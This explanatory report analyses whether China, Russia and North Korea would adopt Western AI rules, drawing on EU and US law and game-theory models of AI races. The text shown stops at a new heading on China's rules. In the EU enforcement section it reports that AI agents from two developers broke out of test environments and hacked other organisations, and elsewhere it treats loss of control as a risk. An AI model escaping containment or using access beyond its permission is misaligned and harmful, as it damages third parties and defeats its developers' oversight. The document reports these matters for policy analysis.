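# Whether China, Russia and North Korea would adopt Western AI restrictions, and what divided rules mean for AI safety

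## What Western AI restrictions are, and what adopting them would mean

Western AI restrictions are limits that the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies have enacted or proposed on building, releasing or using artificial intelligence. People regularly object to tightening them on the grounds that China, Russia and North Korea would not follow. President Donald Trump has made a version of this objection US policy. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

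The strongest form of the objection has two parts. The first is that restraint by some states helps little, because the dangers of advanced AI cross borders. A model that helps someone build a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, does the same damage whichever country it came from. The second is that restraint may also do harm, because the states that hold back fall behind in military strength and in influence over how the technology develops, and their rivals may be less careful.

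Some invented numbers help to separate the two claims. Suppose that Western developers and their rivals each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The chance that at least one side causes one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If Western rules cut the Western risk to 1% and the rivals carry on as before, the total falls to about 11%, nearly all of it from the rivals. If the rivals instead rush to take advantage and double their own risk to 20%, the total rises to about 21%, which is worse than having no rule. So if the rivals don't adopt the rules, restraint is harmful only if they also speed up or cut corners because the West slowed down. It is useless only if Western developers accounted for little of the danger in the first place.

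How strongly a rival would react depends on what the West is restricting, and the phrase "Western AI restrictions" covers very unlike things.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

These rules use three technical terms. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model, usually on specialised chips. Lawmakers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws mostly use training compute as a stand-in. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and change the model, and regulators cannot recall the published parameters.

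The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP of training compute as the rough threshold for such a model. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, so they already cover a Chinese company that offers its model to Europeans through a download or an online interface.

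The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The risks the Commission lists include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

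Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only requests for information. Among the Act's other provisions, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The European Commission says the rules on "high-risk" systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

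The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

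State rules are also unsettled. The Trump administration has tried to override them with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Before any court had ruled on the suits against its 2024 AI law, Colorado replaced it with a lighter one in May 2026. But Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and a co-author of the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their own successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

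At the federal level, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) They promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026); Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

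These restrictions mostly don't cover military AI. The EU AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The main American limit has been a Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, that requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The department can rewrite this directive itself. No treaty is in force on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus.

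Other proposals would slow frontier development itself. Several American AI industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, citing self-improving systems and the possible loss of control over them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the US government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. No Western legislature has enacted a slowdown.

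A rival could gain much more by ignoring some of these measures than others. An American developer that has to report a hack within 72 hours does not fall behind a Chinese one as a result, but it could if it stopped training new models for a year. The objection is therefore weak against duties to test, document and report, which make up most of what now binds frontier developers. It is much stronger against a one-sided slowdown, which has only been proposed.

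Industry groups would dispute the first half of that. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also concerns how fast businesses adopt AI, not who builds the most capable model.

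### There is no common rulebook to adopt

The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so there is no single set of Western rules that China, Russia or North Korea could accept or refuse. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered partnerships among free-market economies in place of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House was planning to press G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Later that month Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

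American allies do not all agree. Daily Sabah reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" at the Shenzhen summit. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

The most prominent refusal of global AI rules in 2026 came from Washington, which does not fit the objection's assumption that the West is ready to restrain itself and China refuses. Still, China's position is limited evidence of what it would accept. A government risks little by endorsing oversight that it expects its main competitor to block, and being open to the UN in general does not show that Beijing would let outsiders inspect a Chinese laboratory. Whether China would adopt Western restrictions depends on which restriction and what counts as adopting it.

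### Four kinds of adoption

A state can take on a restriction in four ways. Each has happened outside AI:

- It can copy a foreign rule into its own law. China modelled its first national limits on vehicle exhaust, from 2000, on the EU's "Euro" standards.
- It can reach the same rule independently. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. Many Western countries already had such bans, but the push came from a scandal at home, after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018.
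- It can join a shared agreement. All three states are parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
- Outside pressure can hold it to the rule. For more than a decade China refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. It gave way in 2022, after Congress had passed a law that threatened to throw those companies off US exchanges.

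Governments can write nearly identical rules without copying each other, so a resemblance between a Chinese rule and a European one does not prove that Europe influenced China. A rule's origin may hardly matter for safety, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities is equally useful whoever thought of it. But origin matters a good deal for forecasting whether a rule will last. A government will probably keep a rule it wanted anyway, even after a quarrel with the West, but may drop one it adopted under pressure once the pressure ends. In AI, the main instrument of pressure is export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad.

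Under an agreement, unlike under parallel national laws, each party accepts its limit on the understanding that the others accept theirs, and the text can provide for verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is complying.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Regulatory fragmentation means that jurisdictions apply different or conflicting rules to the same AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats it as the settled condition of the field. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) are more concerned. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, they describe companies that cannot tell which rules to follow, and argue for deliberate overlap between national rules, partly to stop companies from seeking out the most convenient regulator. Both could be right, because "fragmentation" covers three situations with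 different consequences for safety.

Governments sometimes have different aims. The EU bans AI systems that manipulate people or score them unfairly, citing fundamental rights. Helberg, presenting the American Declaration on AI Opportunity, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". More paperwork or better translation will not resolve such differences, and a developer may fully comply with one country's rules while doing nothing about the danger that worries another.

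Elsewhere, governments share an aim but write different rules for it. New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, California allows 15 days, and Illinois adds independent audits, according to The Paypers. The thresholds differ too. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU rules but falls below New York's threshold. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which campaigns for a single national standard, counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Complying with different rules costs money and takes lawyers' time, but it need not leave a gap in protection, because a developer that reports within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline. Serious problems arise only when two rules contradict each other and no developer can obey both.

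Having rules in one place and none in another is more dangerous than having mismatched rules. It encourages regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer moves an activity to the jurisdiction with weaker rules, and leakage, in which part of a rule's benefit is lost because the restricted activity grows elsewhere. Leakage can occur without anyone moving, if a competitor abroad expands. The objection about China, Russia and North Korea concerns missing rules, so the ample evidence that mismatched rules are expensive does little to support it.

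### Three very different states

China, Russia and North Korea have little in common as AI powers, though the objection tends to group them together. China is one of the two leading AI powers. Its access to American chips is hard to state in a single figure, because chips approved for sale have not necessarily been delivered. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, but none had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. Some Chinese developers also rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the US Commerce Department moved to close in November. Russia and North Korea have no comparable licence count, because US policy is to refuse such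 sales.

| State | AI capability | Access to advanced chips | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | One of the two leading AI powers; several developers near the frontier, many of which publish open weights | Nearly 880,000 US chips approved by 11 May 2026, none shipped by then; some domestic production | Economic growth and parity with the United States, under firm political control at home |
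| Russia | No model at the frontier; domestic assistants from Sber and Yandex; AI in drones and other weapons | Western export controls since 2022; purchases through third countries | Advantage in the war in Ukraine; independence from Western technology |
| North Korea | No known frontier model; uses AI tools in hacking and fraud | UN sanctions and US controls rule out legal purchase | Survival of the regime, through weapons and stolen money |

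The last column is a judgement based on each government's conduct, and reasonable people would word it differently. Judging by the table, a refusal would mean something different in each case. If China stayed outside a limit on training frontier models, the limit could fail, because China can build such models. Russia's refusal would matter most for a ban on autonomous weapons. North Korea could hardly undercut a limit on frontier training with its present resources, but it can download open-weight models, so it has more to gain from what developers in other countries publish than from anything it could train itself.

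### What each kind of evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether these states would adopt a restriction, and none is conclusive alone. Researchers use formal models, mostly from game theory, to work out what a self-interested state would do given certain gains and losses. These models can show the conditions under which restraint is possible between rivals who distrust each other, but they cannot show that Beijing or Moscow weighs the gains and losses as the model assumes.

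A state's own laws are better evidence of what it wants, at least from its companies. They are much weaker evidence of what it enforces, and almost no evidence of what it allows its army or intelligence services to do. Votes and signatures at the UN and elsewhere put a government's position on record, but a government can support a non-binding text with almost no consequences. Voting against a text or refusing to sign it is often more informative, because the government has accepted some embarrassment to do so.

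The three states' conduct under earlier treaties on dangerous technology shows how they behaved when keeping a promise became inconvenient. However, there are few such cases, and an AI model is easier to copy and hide than a missile or a stock of nerve agent. The behaviour of AI developers provides evidence about AI itself. Researchers can look at which companies delayed a release, moved or changed a model after a rule was introduced, but it is hard to separate the rule's effect from the effects of chip prices, competition and other changes in the same months.

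Technical studies of verification examine whether an outsider could detect a secret training run or a diverted shipment of chips. If so, governments would lose one excuse for refusing an agreement, but they could still keep inspectors out.

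## When a rival state gains by following a rule

A government can follow a rule alongside rivals it distrusts, so long as breaking the rule would leave it worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when that is true. Most of this work on AI concerns two rivals who can each slow down or race ahead. A separate theory, from law, is that the attraction of the European market can lead foreign companies and governments to follow EU rules without any agreement.

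### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI or race to build it, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for one state. The other state faces the same table.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

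Each state does best if both hold back, which gives each a payoff of 4. A state that races alone gets ahead but runs a higher risk of disaster, so its payoff is 3. If its rival races, a state does better to race too than to fall behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The outcome is stable if both states hold back or both race, because neither can then gain by changing course alone.

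The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that a state assigns to its rival complying. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply will therefore race, even though it would prefer a working agreement.

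Verification can make that state more confident. It can also reduce the harm if the rival cheats, because a state that finds out early can restart its own programme before it falls far behind. Suppose that this raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1. Holding back is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is better than racing when p is above 1/2. The state that was 60% confident now holds back, even though it is no more confident than before.

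None of this holds if a state that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival complies, and 2 rather than 0 (or 1, with verification) if the rival cheats. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both complied. More trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's compliance would still cheat. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for cheating that is larger than the gain from it.

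So the argument over whether China would keep to a shared limit on frontier AI is largely about whether racing alone is worth more than joint restraint.

### What a state would gain by racing alone

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States would gain less by racing to build superintelligence than supporters of a race expect. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. A race makes sense, they say, only if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. But under those same assumptions, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the system stayed under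 control, the few people in charge of it would hold enormous power at home, which might end American democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the argument with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 1/9 likely to comply. They add that the analysis would still hold if states only mildly preferred joint restraint. The type of game would be the same, but each state would need more trust in its rival to hold back. With the milder preference in the earlier table, the threshold was 2/3, which two hostile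 governments could easily fail to reach.

Another example shows how a state that fears superintelligence might build it anyway. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A state concerned only with survival would go ahead, since 10% is the lower risk. It would stop if it could bring its estimate for China below 10%.

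People who reject an agreement usually put a much higher value on racing alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them and disagrees with both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because a state that fell months behind might never catch up and the temptation to break the treaty would be too strong. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but if superintelligence is as dangerous to build as its critics say, building it is the same act as using it, and a state that has held back can't retaliate afterwards. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

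The post answers with a simple model in which winning the race is worth 1, a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −9. If the chance of disaster is 10%, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9, or 0. Above 10%, a state is better off holding back if its rival does too. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash's 50% is right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. One reader replied that somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning that highly. Most heads of government probably don't think this way, but some people who run AI companies may.

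The post is correct that the harm from losing the race never affects which game the states are in, but that harm does affect how much they must trust each other. If the chance of disaster is 20% and losing is as bad as winning is good, then under the post's model a state should hold back when it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 62%. Aschenbrenner and Ash are therefore wrong to treat the fear of falling behind as proof that no agreement could hold, but right that it makes an agreement harder to reach.

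*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a condition for when a race to build AI that can replace human thinking at most economic and military tasks is a prisoner's dilemma. Let A be the value of building it first and B the value of coming second. Let x be the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and c the harm to each country if either is hasty. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20%. Against a careful rival, haste raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Winning is worth 6 more than coming second, so haste is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 before subtracting the harm. If both governments think the harm is greater than 1.8, they are in an assurance game.

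Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. Cooperation is then easier to sustain if success in any given round is unlikely and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. This suggests that governments should find it easier to agree on limits while the most powerful systems still look distant. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from the research organisation RAND, again links cooperation to shared danger. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

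These models mostly treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. In a situation it calls "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races, which is very close to what opponents of Western restrictions fear. In this model, a pausing state prioritizes safety but may still win, while a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built.

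Their formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about who will succeed, in which the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both sides behave alike. The leader should pause, even against a racing rival, if it thinks losing control would be more than 0.7 times as bad as winning would be good. The laggard should join the pause only if it puts that ratio above about 1.6. Between those values, the leader pauses alone and its chance of winning drops from 73% to 56%, but the chance of catastrophe also falls to about 7%, compared with 15% if both race.

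In this example, one-sided restraint more than halves the danger, even though the rival exploits it. The result depends on the assumption that the race ends when somebody wins, so a loser that keeps going can't cause a disaster later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption favours restraint. The paper is also a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the example is a fair answer to the claim that a pause without China must achieve nothing.

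In these games, China has a reason to keep to a limit on frontier training if its leaders think losing control of AI is a serious possibility and they can verify the agreement. If they think the danger is small or far off, they have a reason to cheat. They have little to gain by breaking testing and reporting rules, which barely slow developers down.

Russia has no frontier model, so it can't gain much by racing alone towards superintelligence and would give up little by promising not to. Lethal autonomous weapons, by contrast, can help Russia in Ukraine now, and much of the harm falls on the enemy rather than on both sides, so restricting them looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. North Korea has even less to gain from joint restraint in hacking and fraud, because it has few digital businesses to protect and needs the money. Other states would have to pay it to stop or punish it for continuing.

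### A race in which safety costs speed

Governments and companies usually decide how many precautions to take and how much delay to accept, rather than simply whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between precaution and speed, and many later papers build on its model.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success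 as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability, and let D be the leader's lead over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety level until the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

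s − D = s(1 − e)

Subtracting s from both sides gives D = se, so s = D/e. If D is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety, so s is 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result and the same reason: at that level, the runner-up no longer gains by skimping on safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%, without either state signing an agreement or adopting the other's rules. The leader can be more careful because its rival minds losing less. The example shows that better relations could reduce the danger even if China refused every Western restriction, though the percentages can't serve as forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

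The formula also shows why export controls may not reduce the chance of disaster. By limiting China's supply of chips, the United States may widen its lead, which makes it easier to be cautious, but it may also make China more hostile. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. By the paper's formulas, a race between two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, has a 55% chance of ending in disaster. If both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, the chance is 70%. The extra danger comes from close races, because two teams that know they are closely matched will drop nearly all their precautions. With five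 teams, the figures rise to 82% and 85%. More competitors usually mean more risk, but extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the finding about information. They added luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, so that a team with a lower score has some chance of winning, and called a race "decisive" if a small advantage nearly always settles it. The original model is the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins. When luck matters, teams gain less by cutting corners, so they take fewer risks. Shared knowledge is then safer than secrecy, because a state that knows it is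 far behind has no reason to gamble. Shared knowledge does more harm than good only in highly decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two episodes from 1957. In the first, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The second episode was the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and set off the space race. Both episodes fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that the model would predict a new case.

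Openness between American and Chinese developers could therefore help or hurt, depending on how closely matched they are and how decisive the race is. Each side can already judge roughly where the other stands from benchmark scores and published weights. An inspection would avoid part of the problem if it confirmed that a rival was keeping to a limit without revealing how good its models were.

The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, the danger rose. If a rival may cause a disaster anyway, a state's own precautions protect it less, and it takes fewer of them. Roussel and colleagues' encouraging figure of 7% assumes the opposite, that the loser can't cause a disaster. Assuming that the loser can is probably more accurate for biological weapons, where the second developer's model could do as much damage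 as the first's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, citing research on how much care states take to avoid casualties in war. Under this assumption, races that involve autocracies are more dangerous, partly because a democracy facing a careless rival becomes less careful itself. This supports part of the objection to Western restraint, but they do not test the assumption for AI. Attitudes to casualties in a distant war also may not show how a ruling party would see an accident that might remove it from power.

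Of the three states, only China is close enough to the frontier to be the runner-up. The gap between it and American developers is small by any measure. In the model, a small gap is dangerous, so enmity makes a large difference to the risk. Russia and North Korea are very hostile to the West but so far behind that the leader could ignore them when choosing its own safety level.

They may still enter the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But a state can sometimes catch up suddenly, by downloading a published model or stealing an unpublished one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of a weak state entering a race because it was hostile enough.

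A leader might persuade such a state to stay out by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The deal can enforce itself, because a side that cheats loses what it was getting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, by offering civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. China might want advanced chips or access to American research in exchange for restraint. It is harder to think of an offer for North Korea that would not also help its hackers.

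### Following EU rules for the sake of the European market

Companies that want to sell abroad have a reason to follow foreign rules. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how the EU spreads its rules this way and named it the Brussels effect. A company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Its home government may later copy the rules, often because exporters that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

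Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen:

- The market must be so large that companies will not give it up.
- The regulator must have the expertise and the penalties to enforce its rules.
- It must want rules that are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away. European consumers stay where they are, but investors can take their money elsewhere.
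- Companies must find it difficult or expensive to treat Europe separately from the rest of the world.

Apple's chargers met all five. The EU required a common charging port, and Apple changed its phones worldwide. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use this example, but they doubt that the AI Act will have the same effect. Writing in 2025, they pointed out that Meta and Apple had treated Europe separately by delaying some AI products there or keeping them out, citing legal uncertainty. Lancieri and colleagues considered a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now see AI as a matter of national power.

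Chinese companies that export physical goods are the most likely to adopt Western AI rules. A manufacturer of medical devices or industrial machinery can't easily run a separate factory for each market, and it already has to prove that its products meet European safety standards. If those products contain AI, the manufacturer will probably build the AI Act's requirements into every unit. But those requirements don't apply until August 2028, so nobody can observe the effect yet. They also deal with ordinary product safety, so they would do little about a model that can help somebody make a pathogen.

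A Chinese developer of frontier models, by contrast, cannot easily confine some of the EU's requirements to one market. A developer trains a model once and offers the same weights everywhere, so if it tests that model for dangerous capabilities or protects it against theft to satisfy the EU, people outside Europe benefit too. Bradford's fifth condition holds fairly well for these requirements. Other safeguards, such as filters and labels, are separate from the model, and a developer can switch them on for European users alone.

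Weak market pressure and weak enforcement are bigger obstacles. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from many of its European users, so it has less to lose than Apple had. The AI Office would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office or assets, and an order to withdraw a model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

There is little sign so far that the AI Act has led Chinese developers to follow its rules. When the Commission published the first signatories of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, the list included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no Chinese developer. A company can comply without signing, so this does not prove that Chinese developers ignore the law. But signing was an easy way to reassure European customers and regulators, and Chinese developers chose not to do it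 at the time.

Elsewhere the record is mixed. Colorado's 2024 law used a "high-risk" category much like the EU's, but Colorado has since replaced that law and the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules, which gives others little reason to copy them. California's SB 53 shares some duties with the AI Act, but large American developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the similarity may be due as much to existing company practice as to the EU's influence.

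Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects any common rules to come from clubs of countries with similar interests. If the EU and Japan formed such a club, for instance, a Chinese company that wanted to sell in both would have a stronger reason to follow its rules.

The Brussels effect gives almost no reason to expect Russian or North Korean compliance. The EU has sanctioned Sber, one of Russia's two main AI developers, since 2022, so Sber has no European sales to protect. North Korea has no lawful AI exports. Sanctions may still be justified, but they remove the commercial incentive that Bradford's theory depends on. Only a promise to reopen market access in return for compliance could restore that incentive, and such a promise would need a negotiated agreement.

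### What the models leave out

Each of these games treats a state as a single person with settled preferences, which Roussel and colleagues admit is a simplification. American governments face an election every two years, and a party that expects to lose office may prefer a quick success to a safer result that its opponents will enjoy. Companies also press governments for the rules they want. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in this with the EU, and that American technology companies have done the same at home. A restriction that would benefit a country could therefore still fail because the people who would lose by it are better organised.

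The models also do not distinguish a state's survival from its rulers' survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could destroy American democracy, but it could also affect the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. The party might want a system that gives enormous power to whoever controls it. It might equally fear an AI that it could not censor or command, or a small group of officials and engineers who could use one against it. Either way, its attitude would depend on the threat to its own rule, which none of these models includes.

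Inspections can threaten rulers as well. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing the inspected state's weaknesses to an enemy. North Korea's government depends on secrecy more than most, so it might reject an otherwise favorable agreement because it could not survive the inspections. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about controls on superintelligence than on AI in general, because a project to build superintelligence would be easier to distinguish from civilian work.

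The most serious omission may be disagreement about the size of the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards. But in the earlier model, where winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −9, one government might put the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 5%. Racing alone would then be worth −1 to the first government, which would rather hold back with its rival, and 0.5 to the second, which would rather race. The second would cheat even if the first offered perfect proof of its own restraint, because distrust is not its reason for racing.

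## What China's AI rules require

China regulates its AI developers too, contrary to the simplest version of the objection, which holds that only Western developers face rules. In practice, a company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it against a national list of forbidden content and file it with the internet regulator. The EU and the US states let developers launch a chatbot without clearing it first. China's laws also offer some evidence of which AI dangers its government takes seriously. The required tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, especially about politics, and none of the main binding rules makes a developer check whether its model could escape human control or help somebody build a pathogen.

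### The binding rules in order

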